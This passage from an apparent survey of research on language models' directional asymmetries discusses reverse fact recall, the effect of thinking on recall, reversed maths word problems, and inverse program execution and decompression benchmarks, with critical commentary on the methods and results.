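Fame had a larger effect than the direction of the question. Gemini-3-Pro recalled 84.6% of its encoded facts from the most visited fifth of the articles, but only 63.3% from the least visited fifth. That 21-point difference is more than twice GPT-5's direction gap. This makes it more likely that the parents' obscurity, and not just the order of the names, lowered GPT-4's score on the celebrity test.

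### Recognising an answer without recalling it

Calderon and colleagues also asked every question with four answer options. In this format, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. The researchers argue that a model with no link from Bobby Paterson to Love and Money should struggle with the reverse question in either format. They conclude that models have the association in both directions and fail only to recall it.

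However, a model can pick the right option without a link from Paterson to the band, for example by elimination. The reverse question about Paterson mentions "three former members of Friends Again", and one of its four options is Friends Again, so a reader who knows nothing about Scottish pop can rule that option out. The direct question also has weak options, since James Grant and Stuart Kerr had both been in Friends Again, but a solver has to know that to rule them out. One example can't show how common such clues are. If they are more common in reverse questions, they could help explain why nine models did better on those.

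A model can also answer a reverse multiple-choice question by answering the direct question for each option. The options are possible subjects, here four bands, so the model can recall who played bass in each band and pick the one that matches Paterson. This would make multiple-choice scores similar in both directions even if the model had no reverse association.

The experiments by Lin and colleagues on invented celebrities support this explanation. When picking a name from four options, their models reliably beat chance only for facts they had learned with the name first, as we would expect if the models were checking each name. The researchers saw the same pattern in a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, so it isn't limited to small models.

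Lin and colleagues also measured which parts of a multiple-choice question most influenced the answer. Their measure, saliency, combines the attention a model gives to a token with how strongly a change in that attention would affect the loss. They applied it to two Llama 2 models, using questions about real celebrities. In the middle and later layers, names had much more influence than descriptions, whether the names were in the question or among the options. This was true even though the models could name all of these celebrities from their descriptions.

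Calderon and colleagues are right that GPT-5 has usually stored something about a fact that it can't recall in reverse, since it can complete the original sentence. But the encoding tasks always require the model to give the object, so they only show that the forward link exists. If a model stores the two directions separately, as Coda-Forno and colleagues suspect, it could pass every encoding task and still lack some of the reverse entries. The multiple-choice results don't rule this out, because a model could use the forward link to check each option. A more informative test would be whether a model can pick the right subject for facts on which it fails the direct question. Forward checking would be little help there, so success would be better evidence of a reverse association, provided that the model couldn't eliminate the wrong options.

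### How thinking helps with recall

Thinking reduced GPT-5's direction gap on encoded facts from nine points to two, raising its score by 12 points on direct questions and 19 on reverse questions. It also narrowed the gap in every other model except Gemini-2.5-Flash and the four Gemma3 models, which are small and had no special training in thinking.

Thinking helps here, which is surprising because the questions ask for a single fact and need no calculation. Calderon and colleagues consider whether thinking just makes answers more varied, so that one of the eight is more likely to be right by luck. That would not make a model more consistent, but models trained to think did become more consistent, and there were more questions they answered correctly nearly every time. The Gemma3 models with at least 4 billion parameters, which the researchers only prompted to reason step by step, became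 less consistent, so luck may explain much of their gain.

A model could also infer the answer from other facts. Asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, a model might recall that the Boardwalk was in Manchester, think of Manchester bands and settle on Oasis. Calderon and colleagues think that such inference matters less than better access to the stored fact. In the models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but did not know without thinking, and less than 20% of those they had not encoded. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't settle the matter, because a model that hasn't stored a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it.

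In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied more directly how thinking helps recall. They tested three models, with thinking on and off, on 2,000 mostly simple questions from SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions. Thinking raised the chance of at least one correct answer even when the models had 100 attempts, so it produced correct answers that repeated attempts without thinking rarely reached.

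In one experiment, researchers replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% with this filler on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so some of the gain came from the extra computation itself. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit grew until the filler reached about 2,000 tokens and then declined. Filler of any length did worse than real thinking.

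The content of the thinking matters too. Without thinking, the model answered "Jitari Malla" when asked for the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then switched thinking off and gave the model the facts from its list, leaving out the statement that identified the tenth king. It still answered correctly, but it named the seventh king when meaningless text of similar length replaced the list. Across both collections, recalled facts helped more than filler of the same length. Gekhman and colleagues call this factual priming, by analogy with how thinking of one concept helps people remember related ones.

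Priming can also mislead a model, because some of the facts the model recalls may be invented. On EntityQuestions, 71.1% of answers were correct when every checkable fact in the thinking was true, compared with 32.2% when at least one was false. Part of this difference arises because harder questions produce more errors in both the thinking and the answer, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

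Gekhman and colleagues did not compare direct and reverse questions, so their results don't explain why GPT-5 gained more on the reverse ones. A plausible reason is that thinking lets a model replace a reverse question with direct ones. It can write down a candidate band, recall the bassist and check whether the name matches, much as Gemini 2.5 Flash did with the invented celebrities. If so, a small gap between direct and reverse questions with thinking would show that the model can find the answer, but not that it has learned the fact in reverse.

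Models may not yet be very good at this kind of search. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, tested four reasoning models with and without an added instruction to think step by step. They found that, by default, the models don't reason about stored facts as well as they could, and that reinforcement learning can improve this reasoning. Most such training rewards mathematics and programming, where recalling an obscure name is seldom the hard part.

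### Poems and human memory

The order in the training data is much easier to guess for poems and novels, because hardly anyone writes them out backward. Zhang, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4 about 20 poems. It gave the next line 95% of the time and the previous line 5% of the time. The test is too small to show much about poems in general, but if they asked for one line per poem in each direction, that is 19 successes against one, which would happen by chance at most about 4 times in 100,000. Allen-Zhu and Li found a similar asymmetry with *Pride and Prejudice*, where GPT-4 gave the next sentence 65.9% of the time and the previous one 0.8%.

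These gaps are far larger than the one in WikiProfile. Many documents may state a fact about a band, in different orders, but every copy of a poem has its lines in the same order. The results for poems therefore look more like those for invented facts, where the researchers controlled the order.

GPT-4 could sometimes get around the problem. Allen-Zhu and Li found that it could produce the Bible verse before a given one if it first wrote out the given verse's number, then subtracted one and recited the verse with that number. They suggest adding line numbers to training documents to make such searches easier. Without numbers, the model could recite a poem from the beginning and stop just before the given line, which again uses only the forward direction.

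Many people would do the same. Most of us can say the alphabet backward only slowly, and psychologists have found in many experiments that people have more trouble recalling sequences backward than forward. Berglund and colleagues cite a 1995 study by Li and Lewandowsky in which changing the visual and spatial features of the material affected backward recall but not forward recall, which suggests that people use different processes for the two directions. But these experiments tested recall of sequences, so they are a better comparison for the poems than for the questions about Tom Cruise and his mother. Berglund and colleagues know of no human effect as stark as GPT-3's complete failure to reverse the invented facts.

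Calderon and colleagues compare their results with two other features of human memory. In the tip-of-the-tongue state, people are sure they know a word but can't produce it, and thinking about related things often brings it back. People also often expect to recognise an answer they can't recall. The parallels are suggestive, but the researchers do not claim that the models remember as people do.

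For facts such as who someone's mother is, a fair comparison would need two groups of people, one to name celebrities' parents and one to name the parents' children, because anyone asked both questions could use one to answer the other. The participants would also need to know the parents' names already, and such people may be hard to find for most of the 1,573 pairs.

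## Mathematics problems and questions worked back from the answer

A question about Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son tests recall as well as reversal, but a mathematics word problem contains every fact the solver needs. Large collections of these problems with known answers already exist, and the problems are easy to reverse. Researchers who reversed them in 2023 and 2024 found very large gaps between models' performance on the original and reversed versions. A more careful test in 2026 found that some models do worse on reversed problems and others do better.

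### The first reversed collections

Deb and colleagues started with three collections of school arithmetic problems, the best known being GSM8K. A program skipped the first number in each problem and blanked out the second. The model had to fill in the blank, given the original answer and eight worked examples.

Guo and colleagues used 800 problems from GSM8K and 600 from another collection, MathQA. They had GPT-4 rewrite each one as an ordinary question about the hidden number. These are the results on GSM8K:

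| Model | Forward, Deb and colleagues | Inverse, Deb and colleagues | Forward, Guo and colleagues | Inverse, Guo and colleagues |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | 92.8% | 38.6% | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 58.4% | 10.8% | 77.4% | 52.2% |
| Llama-2-70B | 37.0% | 6.8% | 52.1% | 30.2% |

On MathQA, GPT-3.5 fell from 63.5% to 44.6% and Llama-2-70B from 42.0% to 29.7%.

GPT-3.5 had a gap of 48 points in one test and 25 in the other, although both used GSM8K. One likely reason for the difference is the form of the question. In the fill-in-the-blank version, the fruit problem would still include the question of how many fruits there are in total, along with the answer 27, and the model would have to work out that it should find the number of oranges.

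Deb and colleagues had GPT-3.5 restate each problem before solving it, with $x$ in place of the blank and the known answer included as one of the facts. Its score rose from 10.8% to 36.1% on GSM8K and from 14.5% to 71.7% on MultiArith, a collection of easier problems. Restating the problem in ordinary words, without an $x$, helped less. The quantities and the relations between them stayed the same throughout, so over half of the original gap came from difficulty in setting up the problem. Setting up an equation is part of working backward, but a model that can do it when prompted has more than a surface mapping.

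Extra steps could also explain some of the results. If an inverse problem takes twice as many steps and each step is equally reliable, a forward accuracy of 52.1% implies an inverse accuracy of about 27%, close to the 30.2% that Guo and colleagues found for Llama-2-70B. The same calculation gives 60% for GPT-3.5, somewhat above the actual 52.2%. Extra steps are less likely to explain GPT-4's fall from 92.8% to 38.6%, since the inverse would need almost 13 times as many. But that comparison used only the awkward fill-in-the-blank format.

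Both collections probably contain some bad questions. Of the two examples that Guo and colleagues gave GPT-4 to imitate, the one about Ann and her brother is inconsistent, because its stated answer of 9 would be correct only if the 27 in the question were 21. To check the new questions, they had GPT-4 solve each one several times and reviewed by hand only those where its answers disagreed. If a new question repeated the mistake in the example, GPT-4 would presumably have answered every time that Ann is 12, and the question could have entered the test with 9 as its correct answer. Still, about a third of the questions would have to be wrong in this way to explain GPT-3.5's fall from 77.4% to 52.2%.

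Deb and colleagues read 50 of the GSM8K inverses that their best method got wrong and found that every blank had a definite value. In ten of the problems, a reader could fill in the blank without using the answer. One of these ten says that Carla dresses 3/4 of her octuplets in purple and a blank share in blue. A model that gets this problem wrong has misread it or made a slip, so its failure is not evidence about whether it can work backward.

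A later test found a much smaller gap for GPT-4. In *CogMath*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) put each problem through nine checks, such as changing its numbers, removing a necessary condition or redefining a formula. In the ninth, they gave the answer and hid a number, which the model had to recover. They scored each check only on the problems that the model had solved in their original form. The ninth check was one of the four main weaknesses of the seven models tested.

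GPT-4 solved 95.4% of the original GSM8K problems and passed the last stage of the test on 83.2%. That stage combined finding the hidden number with answering a question about an intermediate step. If passing required both, GPT-4 must have recovered the hidden number at least 83.2% of the time, more than twice as often as in the test by Deb and colleagues. Human annotators rejected 5% of a sample of the hidden-number questions, so a few points of the remaining gap may come from bad questions.

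On MATH, a collection of harder competition problems, some models had no gap. Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 61.5% of the original problems and passed the last stage on 65.9%.

### How ReverseMath turns a problem around

Zhao and colleagues set out to reverse problems automatically without producing ones like Ann's. Their method has four steps, which would work as follows on the fruit problem:

1. Masking. A program finds all the numbers in the problem, including those written as words, and hides one at random, say the 8.
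2. Answer conditioning. The program adds the original answer, 27, as a known fact, and appends a question about the hidden number. The text now contains two questions, the old one and the new one.
3. Rewriting. Gemini-3-Flash, a Google model, rewrites this as a natural problem that asks only for Morisette's oranges.
4. Verification. Gemini-3-Flash tries to solve the new problem without being told the hidden number. It can also report that the problem has no unique answer or gives the answer away. A program accepts the problem only if Gemini's answer equals the hidden number, and otherwise the process starts again.

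Verification would catch the problem about Ann, because Gemini would answer 12 and the program would expect 9. It also catches subtler faults. One original problem is to count the ways seven people can sit at a round table if no two of the three people Pierre, Rosa and Thomas sit together. If the "three" is hidden, the reader can still find it by counting the names.

Zhao and colleagues tested 20 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, taking ten answers to each problem. The table shows five of the models on four of the six collections, with scores on the original problems first and on the reversed ones second. MATH-500 is a selection from MATH, and AIME is a difficult American competition for high-school students.

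| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 96.6 / 96.5 | 69.0 / 74.2 | 56.8 / 37.5 | 41.8 / 28.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.1 / 84.7 | 62.2 / 64.5 | 40.0 / 31.8 | 32.1 / 22.9 |
| Gemma3-12B | 93.5 / 93.8 | 74.2 / 71.4 | 20.7 / 33.2 | 14.3 / 46.4 |
| Llama3.1-70B | 86.5 / 81.8 | 50.4 / 54.1 | 8.2 / 4.3 | 1.1 / 23.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 28.2 / 19.0 | 14.9 / 11.8 | 0.4 / 2.9 | 0.0 / 7.9 |

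The large gap on GSM8K has disappeared, at least for strong models. Models that solved 90% or more of the original problems lost at most 4.2 points when the problems were reversed. Weaker models lost more, up to 14.5 points for Mixtral-8x7B.

The AIME results depend on the type of model. Nine of the 20 models belong to families built to think at length (DeepSeek-R1, Nemotron and Qwen3). All nine did worse on the reversed AIME 2024 problems, and six did worse on those from AIME 2025. The other eleven all did better on the reversed AIME 2025 problems, and eight of them did better on those from AIME 2024.

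The losses may be partly due to a limit on answer length. Zhao and colleagues cut off AIME answers at 8,192 tokens. When Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) allowed about twice as many tokens in *Constructing Reverse Thinking*, DeepSeek-R1-32B used an average of 10,500 tokens per AIME 2024 problem, so the lower limit must have cut off many of its answers. If the reversed problems take longer to solve, the limit would have cut off more answers to those problems, causing some of the fall from 56.8% to 37.5%.

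Zhao and colleagues explain the gains by the low starting scores and the small number of problems. Only 28 problems remain from each year, so Gemma3-12B's rise from 14.3% to 46.4% on AIME 2025 is equivalent to going from 4 problems to 13. But chance variation in the answers would not make eleven models improve together. The reversed problems are probably easier for these models. An AIME answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, but the numbers in a problem's text are often small, so a model may be able to guess one or try a few values.

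A model that had memorised the original text could recall the hidden number, but memorisation can't explain every model's gain. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, before the AIME 2025 problems existed, and the 70-billion-parameter version's score still rose from 1.1% to 23.2%.

### How the filter affects difficulty

Verification probably also makes the reversed problems easier. A reversed problem enters the test only if Gemini-3-Flash can solve it, while an original problem doesn't have to pass this check. If Gemini fails, the method can try again with another number, so it tends to select inverses that Gemini can solve. This lowers the measured direction gap and could make it negative.

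The published success rates don't show how strong this effect is, because they count problems rather than attempts. The method produced an accepted reversal for 28 of the 30 problems in each AIME set and for at least 96% of the problems in the other collections. But a problem with six numbers could count as a success even if the filter rejected five of its inverses. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier may reject good problems because they are too hard for it.

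The filter can also let through problems with more than one answer, because Gemini labels an answer unique when it has found only one. A model that gives a correct answer Gemini missed gets no credit. This error would make the reversed problems look harder, so it works against the bias from filtering out difficult ones.

A fairer comparison would apply the same filter to the original problems, keeping only those that Gemini solves. Reporting scores by the number of attempts Gemini needed would also show whether models do worse on inverses that it found on its first try or after several.

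### Which problems a model gains and loses

Zhao and colleagues also compared each original problem with its reversal, counting a problem as solved if most of the ten answers were correct. The figures in the table are averages over the models, and the last two columns are calculated from the others. The first row comes from the English part of MGSM, a multilingual version of GSM8K.

| Collection | Original solved | Reversed solved | Only original solved | Only reversed solved | Solved originals lost on reversal |
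|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MGSM, English | 76.1% | 71.2% | 14.1% | 9.2% | 19% |
| MATH-500 | 51.7% | 53.9% | 13.5% | 15.7% | 26% |
| AIME 2024 | 13.9% | 18.1% | 7.3% | 11.5% | 53% |
| AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 21.9% | 7.8% | 15.7% | 56% |

On MATH-500, models did slightly better on the reversed problems overall, but they failed the reversals of about a quarter of the problems they had solved. Some such failures are due to chance, especially on AIME, where a model may solve a problem on about half of its attempts.

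When models solved a problem but failed its reversal, the reversal was usually hard for other models too. Zhao and colleagues measured the difficulty of a reversed problem by the share of attempts that failed, across all models. On MATH-500, the reversals that models failed after solving the original had an average difficulty of 0.72, compared with 0.46 for all reversed problems.

On AIME 2024, the corresponding figure was 0.79 for the lost problems, and the average for all reversed problems was 0.82. Zhao and colleagues also take the 0.79 as a sign that the reversals were hard. But the lost problems were no harder than the rest, so their difficulty doesn't explain why models lost those in particular.

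Models from the same family tended to lose the same problems. For each pair of models, Zhao and colleagues divided the number of problems both lost by the number at least one lost. On MATH-500, this overlap averaged 0.38 for pairs from the same family and 0.18 for pairs from different families. The researchers suggest several causes, including shared training data and memorised answers.

The clustering was weakest on GSM8K, from 2021, where the overlap was 0.14 within families and 0.10 between them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On AIME 2025, the overlap was 0.40 within families and 0.10 between them. If memorised answers were the main cause, the clustering should instead be strongest on old, widely copied problems. Part of the gap on AIME 2025 may arise because a model can only lose a problem if it solved the original. The Llama and Mistral models solved at most 1.1% of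 the originals, so they had almost no losses to share with DeepSeek-R1.

Another comparison used GSM-Symbolic, which keeps the structure of GSM8K problems but changes details such as names and numbers. When models could still solve a problem after such changes, they often failed its reversal. This fits the idea that a model can store a procedure that works with new numbers but not in reverse. However, almost any second test will produce some failures among the problems a model passed on the first. The comparison would be stronger if it also counted the problems models solved in reverse but failed with new numbers.

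### Do models repeat the answers they remember?

Answer anchoring, such as answering "27" when the question asks for the oranges, would be better evidence of memorisation. Zhao and colleagues found that it happens, but rarely. The share of answers to altered problems that matched the original answer was:

| Altered problems | Same as the original answer |
|---|---:|
| AgentCoMa (arithmetic with common sense), reversed | 0.2% |
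| AIME 2025, reversed | 0.4% |
| AIME 2024, reversed | 1.1% |
| GSM8K, reversed and rewritten | 1.4% |
| MGSM, reversed | 1.8% |
| GSM-Symbolic, new numbers | 1.8% |
| MATH-500, reversed | 2.9% |
| GSM8K, reversed without rewriting | 5.7% |

Even when a model solved the original problem but failed its reversal, it gave the original answer in only 0.7% to 3.7% of cases, depending on the collection.

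Zhao and colleagues write that reversal produces more matches with the original answer than GSM-Symbolic does, which would suggest a stronger tendency to repeat remembered answers. Their figures support this only for the version without rewriting, which had a match rate of 5.7%, compared with 1.8% for GSM-Symbolic and 1.4% for the finished GSM8K reversals. The version without rewriting still contains the original question, so a model that gives the original answer may just be answering one of the two questions it was asked.

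The other matches could also occur without memory, because every reversed problem includes the original answer as a given fact. A model that had never seen the fruit problem could still copy the 27 from the prompt. GSM-Symbolic doesn't add the old answer to the prompt, so a match there is better evidence of memory, though small whole numbers sometimes match by coincidence.

Matches were generally rarer on newer collections, as we would expect if models had memorised the older ones. But answers to AIME problems are often three-digit numbers, which a wrong calculation is less likely to produce by chance. Zhao and colleagues call their evidence for memorisation suggestive and say that confirming it would require access to the training data.

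Their example of anchoring is strange. The original answer is 20, and the correct answer to the reversed problem is −1 feet. The model calculates 100 − 101 = −1, writes that a number of feet can't be negative, and then gives 100 − |−1| = 20. That last step is wrong, since the result should be 99, and the jump to 20 looks like an attempt to reach a particular number. But a negative length is a good reason to doubt the answer, and the prompt should have contained the 20. The example also shows that the filter let through an unnatural problem. Arithmetic inconsistencies of this sort appeared in 16.9% of the matches on reversed GSM8K problems, or about 0.2% of all answers to them.

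The low rates don't rule out surface mappings, because a model could apply a stored recipe to the new numbers without repeating the old answer. For example, applying the forward recipe to the 5 and the 27 in the reversed fruit problem gives 5 + 27 + 10 + 13.5 = 55.5. Counting wrong answers that match the forward recipe would test for surface mappings more directly than counting repeats of 27.

### Larger and newer models

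Zhao and colleagues tested models that are much weaker than the strongest ones of late 2026. Gemini-3-Flash solved every reversed problem in their test, but only because their method discarded the problems it failed to solve.

Liu, Li and colleagues published newer scores in September 2026, for open models with up to 32 billion parameters. Their test has 100 problems of each of three types: finding an original condition from the answer, finding the conditions behind an intermediate result, and diagnosing an error in a solution. Qwen3-1.7B scored 79.3% on this test and 88.2% on MATH-500, while Qwen3-14B scored 90.3% and 93.6%. Larger models seem to have less trouble with reversed problems, but the two tests contain different problems, so these differences aren't direction gaps. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reversed problems for the study's training data and checked its own answers to them, which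 is a weaker safeguard than comparing each answer with a hidden number.

In the same study, GPT-5 did better than the smaller open models but still failed some problems. The test used 171 existing problems that the researchers thought were easier to solve by working backward. The large commercial models overlooked possible cases, relied on unchecked assumptions, or ignored constraints such as a requirement that the answer be a whole number. They made no obvious arithmetic mistakes and didn't run out of space. Any hard problem can produce such oversights, and without matching forward problems there is no way to tell whether working backward made them more common.

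### From an answer to a whole question

Hiding a whole phrase instead of one number makes the task less constrained. Deb and colleagues tried this with 100 GSM8K problems in a small extension of their test, accepting any replacement that led to the given answer. GPT-3.5 succeeded on 22, though it solved 80 of the original problems.

Fourteen of those 22 successes were trivial because GPT-3.5 only repeated the given answer. In one problem, a football team played 22 games, and the question is how many they won, with the answer given as 15. The hidden sentence was that they won 8 more games than they lost. GPT-3.5 filled the gap with "They won 15 games", which is correct but involves no reasoning about the other facts. When GPT-3.5 restated the problem and used a program to solve the equations, it succeeded on 38 problems, and only one of those successes was trivial.

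Ranaldi and Pucci (2025), in *Exploring Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models*, removed the entire question. In their example, Henry makes two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. The model receives these facts and the answer, 25 miles, and has to reconstruct the question of how far he travelled between the stops.

In one version the model received a short answer, and in another it received a full worked solution. On a set of medical exam questions, the worked solution raised GPT-4's score for reconstructing the question from 62.8 to 90.2. On GSM8K, it scored 94.3 with worked solutions. But a solution to Henry's problem typically ends with the statement that he travelled 25 miles between his first and second stops, and the model only has to rephrase that statement as a question. Ranaldi and Pucci acknowledge that the solutions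 may contain important parts of the question.

Their scoring also has a weakness. They used BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning by comparing the vectors that a language model assigns to their words. "How far is it from the start to the second stop?" is very similar to the right question, but its answer is 45. They repeated part of the test with GPT-4 as a judge and got similar scores. However, the judge compared the new question with the original rather than checking that the new question leads to the given answer.

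Balepur, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Question Answering*, left out the context as well, giving a model only an answer. They asked it for a one-sentence question that had this as its sole correct answer and did not mention it. They compared this with ordinary question answering for 16 models, using 3,443 question-answer pairs. The answers were of four kinds: whole numbers from 100 to 999, numbers with a unit or description such as "127 countries", well-known names and facts, and obscure names and facts.

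Whether models were better at answering questions or at writing them for a given answer depended on the kind of answer. For whole numbers, every model did much better at answering, by over 80 points for Command-R and Llama 3. For names and other textual answers, models did slightly better at writing questions in 31 of 32 comparisons. GPT-4o judged whether the questions were valid and agreed with human annotators 90% of the time. A smaller sample marked by people showed the same pattern.

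The advantage for textual answers arises because the inverse task accepts many responses. "Who painted The Starry Night?" has one right answer, but any valid question about Vincent van Gogh counts as a success. The models' failure on numbers is surprising because a number also has many valid questions, some of them trivial. For 488, a model could ask "What is 487 + 1?" This is hardly more difficult than the forward task, which consisted of one-step calculations such as 26 times 4.

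Given the answer 488, GPT-4 wrote the question "What is the sum of the first eight prime numbers?" When asked this question, it correctly answered 77. In 33% of cases, Claude 3 Opus wrote a question that didn't fit the given answer and then answered it correctly. Given "127 countries", it asked how many members of the United Nations have no veto in the Security Council, and later answered 188. These models could do the calculation that would have exposed the mistake, but they didn't use it when they wrote the question.

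Many of the failed questions had several steps, like the one about primes, while the valid ones were usually single calculations or familiar facts, such as asking how many days are in a leap year when the answer was 366. Balepur and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences taught the models to favour complicated questions. Another likely cause is that the models answered immediately, so they wrote a question such as "the sum of the first eight prime numbers" before working out its answer. Telling GPT-4 to think step by step raised its accuracy on numerical answers by about 15 points, but its accuracy was still well below what it achieved on the forward task. Balepur and colleagues did not test models trained to think at length, which could check a question and replace it before replying.

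Some models hardly used the number they were given. Llama 3 70B produced 379 duplicate questions for the 900 whole numbers, and since a question with one correct answer can fit only one of those numbers, most of the duplicates must have been wrong. Claude 3 Haiku responded to the number 800 with "How many days are there in a year?" These errors are much closer to a surface mapping than most of the errors on reversed word problems, because the models produced a familiar question with a numerical answer, whatever number they were given.

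## Running programs backwards and undoing edits

Researchers can check a model's proposed input to a computer program by running the program on it, even if many inputs produce the same output. Checking whether an invented question has the answer 488 requires the judgment of a person or another model. As in a word problem, the prompt contains everything the model needs except knowledge of the programming language. Researchers can also generate as many new programs as they like, so a model is unlikely to have seen a particular program together with its output.

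### Predicting an input from an output

For *CRUXEval*, Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024) had the language model Code Llama 34B write about 102,000 short Python functions with sample inputs. Each function uses a standard operation on strings, lists or dictionaries, such as padding a string with zeros. The researchers ran the functions to get the outputs, discarded functions that involved randomness or more than simple arithmetic, and picked 800 of the rest at random. These are 3 to 13 lines long, and the researchers think a good programmer could work each one out in about a minute without taking notes.

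Each function gives two tasks. In output prediction, the model gets the function and an input and must state the output. In input prediction, it gets the function and an output and must find any input that produces it. *More* (2026), which trains models on both tasks, classifies output prediction as deduction and input prediction as abduction.

One of the functions removes every "a" from the end of a string, then removes every "e" from the end of what is left. The input "xxxxaaee" ends in "e", so the first step removes nothing. The second step removes both e's, and the function returns "xxxxaa". GPT-4 answered "xxxx", as if the function then removed the a's too.

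In the inverse task, the output is "xxxxaa" and the solver undoes the steps in reverse order. Before the e's came off, the string must have been "xxxxaa" followed by at least one "e", because otherwise the first step would have removed the a's. Before that, any number of a's could have stood at the very end. The preimages are therefore all the strings of the form

$$\text{xxxxaa} + (\text{one or more e's}) + (\text{zero or more a's}),$$

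such as "xxxxaae", "xxxxaaee" and "xxxxaaea". GPT-4 answered "xxxxaae", which is correct, although a marker that accepted only "xxxxaaee" would have rejected it. So GPT-4 got the inverse right on a function that it had failed to run forward.

The drawback of accepting any preimage is that many common functions leave their own output unchanged. Sorting a sorted list does nothing, and neither does converting lowercase text to lowercase. With such a function, a model can pass by copying the output, without working backward at all. (Copying fails in the example above, since the function turns "xxxxaa" into "xxxx".)

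When an inverse problem has only one answer, it can even be easier than running the function forwards. Another function takes a list of $n$ numbers and adds $n - 1$ more to the end. Its output is easy to get wrong because the list grows while the function reads from it, so working it out means following every step. But if the output has nine numbers, the input must be the first five. GPT-4 gave only the first three.

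When GPT-4 answered immediately, it scored 63% on output prediction and 67% on input prediction. When it reasoned step by step, it scored 81% and 75%, so output prediction went from 4 points behind input prediction to 6 points ahead. Reasoning probably helped output prediction more because a program already lists its steps in forward order, so the model only has to write down the result of each one. To predict an input, it also has to work out what the steps should be. Across models, scores on the two tasks were strongly correlated, although Gu and colleagues had expected the tasks to require rather different abilities.

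### Inverse execution with many possible pasts

A debugger lets a programmer pause a running program and look at its variables. Some debuggers can also step backward, but only by replaying a recorded run. Beck, Gehring and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python*, trained language models to do this without a recording. Given a program and the values of its variables at some point, the models predict either a later state or an earlier state that could have led to the given one.

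Many earlier states could usually have led to the same result. A sorted list of ten different numbers could have started in any of $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ orders, and the sum of two numbers doesn't determine the numbers. The models therefore learn a probability distribution over possible earlier states, and a user can sample several of them. This could be useful for testing software, which requires varied inputs.

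Beck and colleagues first scored the models by comparing each predicted state with the one that had actually occurred. By this measure the models did worse backward than forward, but it counts valid alternatives as errors. On CRUXEval, they instead ran the function on each predicted input and checked the output. These are their scores, with the older ones for comparison:

| Model | Output prediction | Input prediction | Direction gap |
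|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Code Llama 34B | 46% | 50% | −4 |
| GPT-4, immediate answer | 63% | 67% | −4 |
| GPT-4, step by step | 81% | 75% | 6 |
| Neural debugger, 1.8 billion parameters | 48.0% or 57.7% | 53.6% | −5.6 or 4.1 |
| Neural debugger, 32 billion parameters | 77.9% or 83.2% | 66.5% | 11.4 or 16.7 |

The neural debuggers have two output scores because Beck and colleagues used two prompts. The higher score comes from the prompt that includes the function's return line. For the smaller model, the sign of the gap between input and output scores depends on the prompt, so a gap of a few points on CRUXEval is weak evidence about which direction is harder.

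The larger model has a clear gap with either prompt, which may be because of its training. Beck and colleagues trained the smaller model from scratch on runs in both directions. They built the larger one from Code World Model, which Meta had already trained on records of a huge number of forward runs, so it had much more training in the forward direction. The two models also differ in size, so this comparison can't show whether training explains the gap.

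Both neural debuggers answered in one jump, without writing down the states in between. In a further experiment, Beck and colleagues varied how many states the jump skipped. Accuracy fell in both directions as the jump got longer, and more steeply for the smaller models.

*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) tested newer models on longer programs, mostly solutions to contest problems, but only in the forward direction. When allowed to think at length, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol predicted 93.0% of outputs correctly on inputs that led to short runs, and 77.0% on inputs that made the same programs run longer. With minimal thinking, it scored 46.2% on the short runs and about 33% on the longer ones.

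The best model scored 16 points lower on longer runs with no change of direction. However, the longer inputs also changed which parts of the program ran and what values they produced. Even a recent model depended heavily on thinking to follow a program, so a low inverse score from a model that had to answer immediately would be hard to interpret.

### Compressing and decompressing text

Maveli and colleagues wanted functions that lose no information, so that each output would have one preimage. Their benchmark, RoundTripCodeEval, uses four methods of lossless compression:

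- Run-length encoding replaces repeated characters with a count, so "aaabbbcc" becomes "a3b3c2".
- Lempel–Ziv–Welch (LZW) builds a dictionary of strings that have already appeared and replaces them with numbers.
- Huffman coding gives common characters shorter codes than rare ones.
- Arithmetic coding represents the whole text as one number between 0 and 1.

The model has to either compress or decompress a text, and the prompt contains the code of either the compressor or the decompressor, which makes four tasks. If the prompt contains the program for the task, the model can follow it. If it contains the opposite program, the model has to work out how to reverse it.

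The two versions are well matched because they have the same correct answer. The answer for "aaabbbcc" is "a3b3c2" whichever program is in the prompt, so a difference in scores can't come from one version having a longer answer or more valid answers.

Maveli and colleagues tested 15 open models with 1 to 33 billion parameters on 250 texts, including short patterned strings, lines from server logs, configuration files and small tables. Models with fewer than 4 billion parameters solved almost none of the tasks. The table gives results for the best model, QwQ-32B, which its developers trained to reason at length. A task counts as solved if at least one of five attempts is right.

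| Method | Compress, following the compressor | Compress, reversing the decompressor | Decompress, following the decompressor | Decompress, reversing the compressor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Run-length | 57.6% | 66.8% | 53.2% | 61.2% |
| LZW | 18.0% | 18.7% | 12.6% | 15.4% |
| Arithmetic | 27.6% | 41.6% | 2.3% | 2.9% |
| Huffman | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 11.1% |

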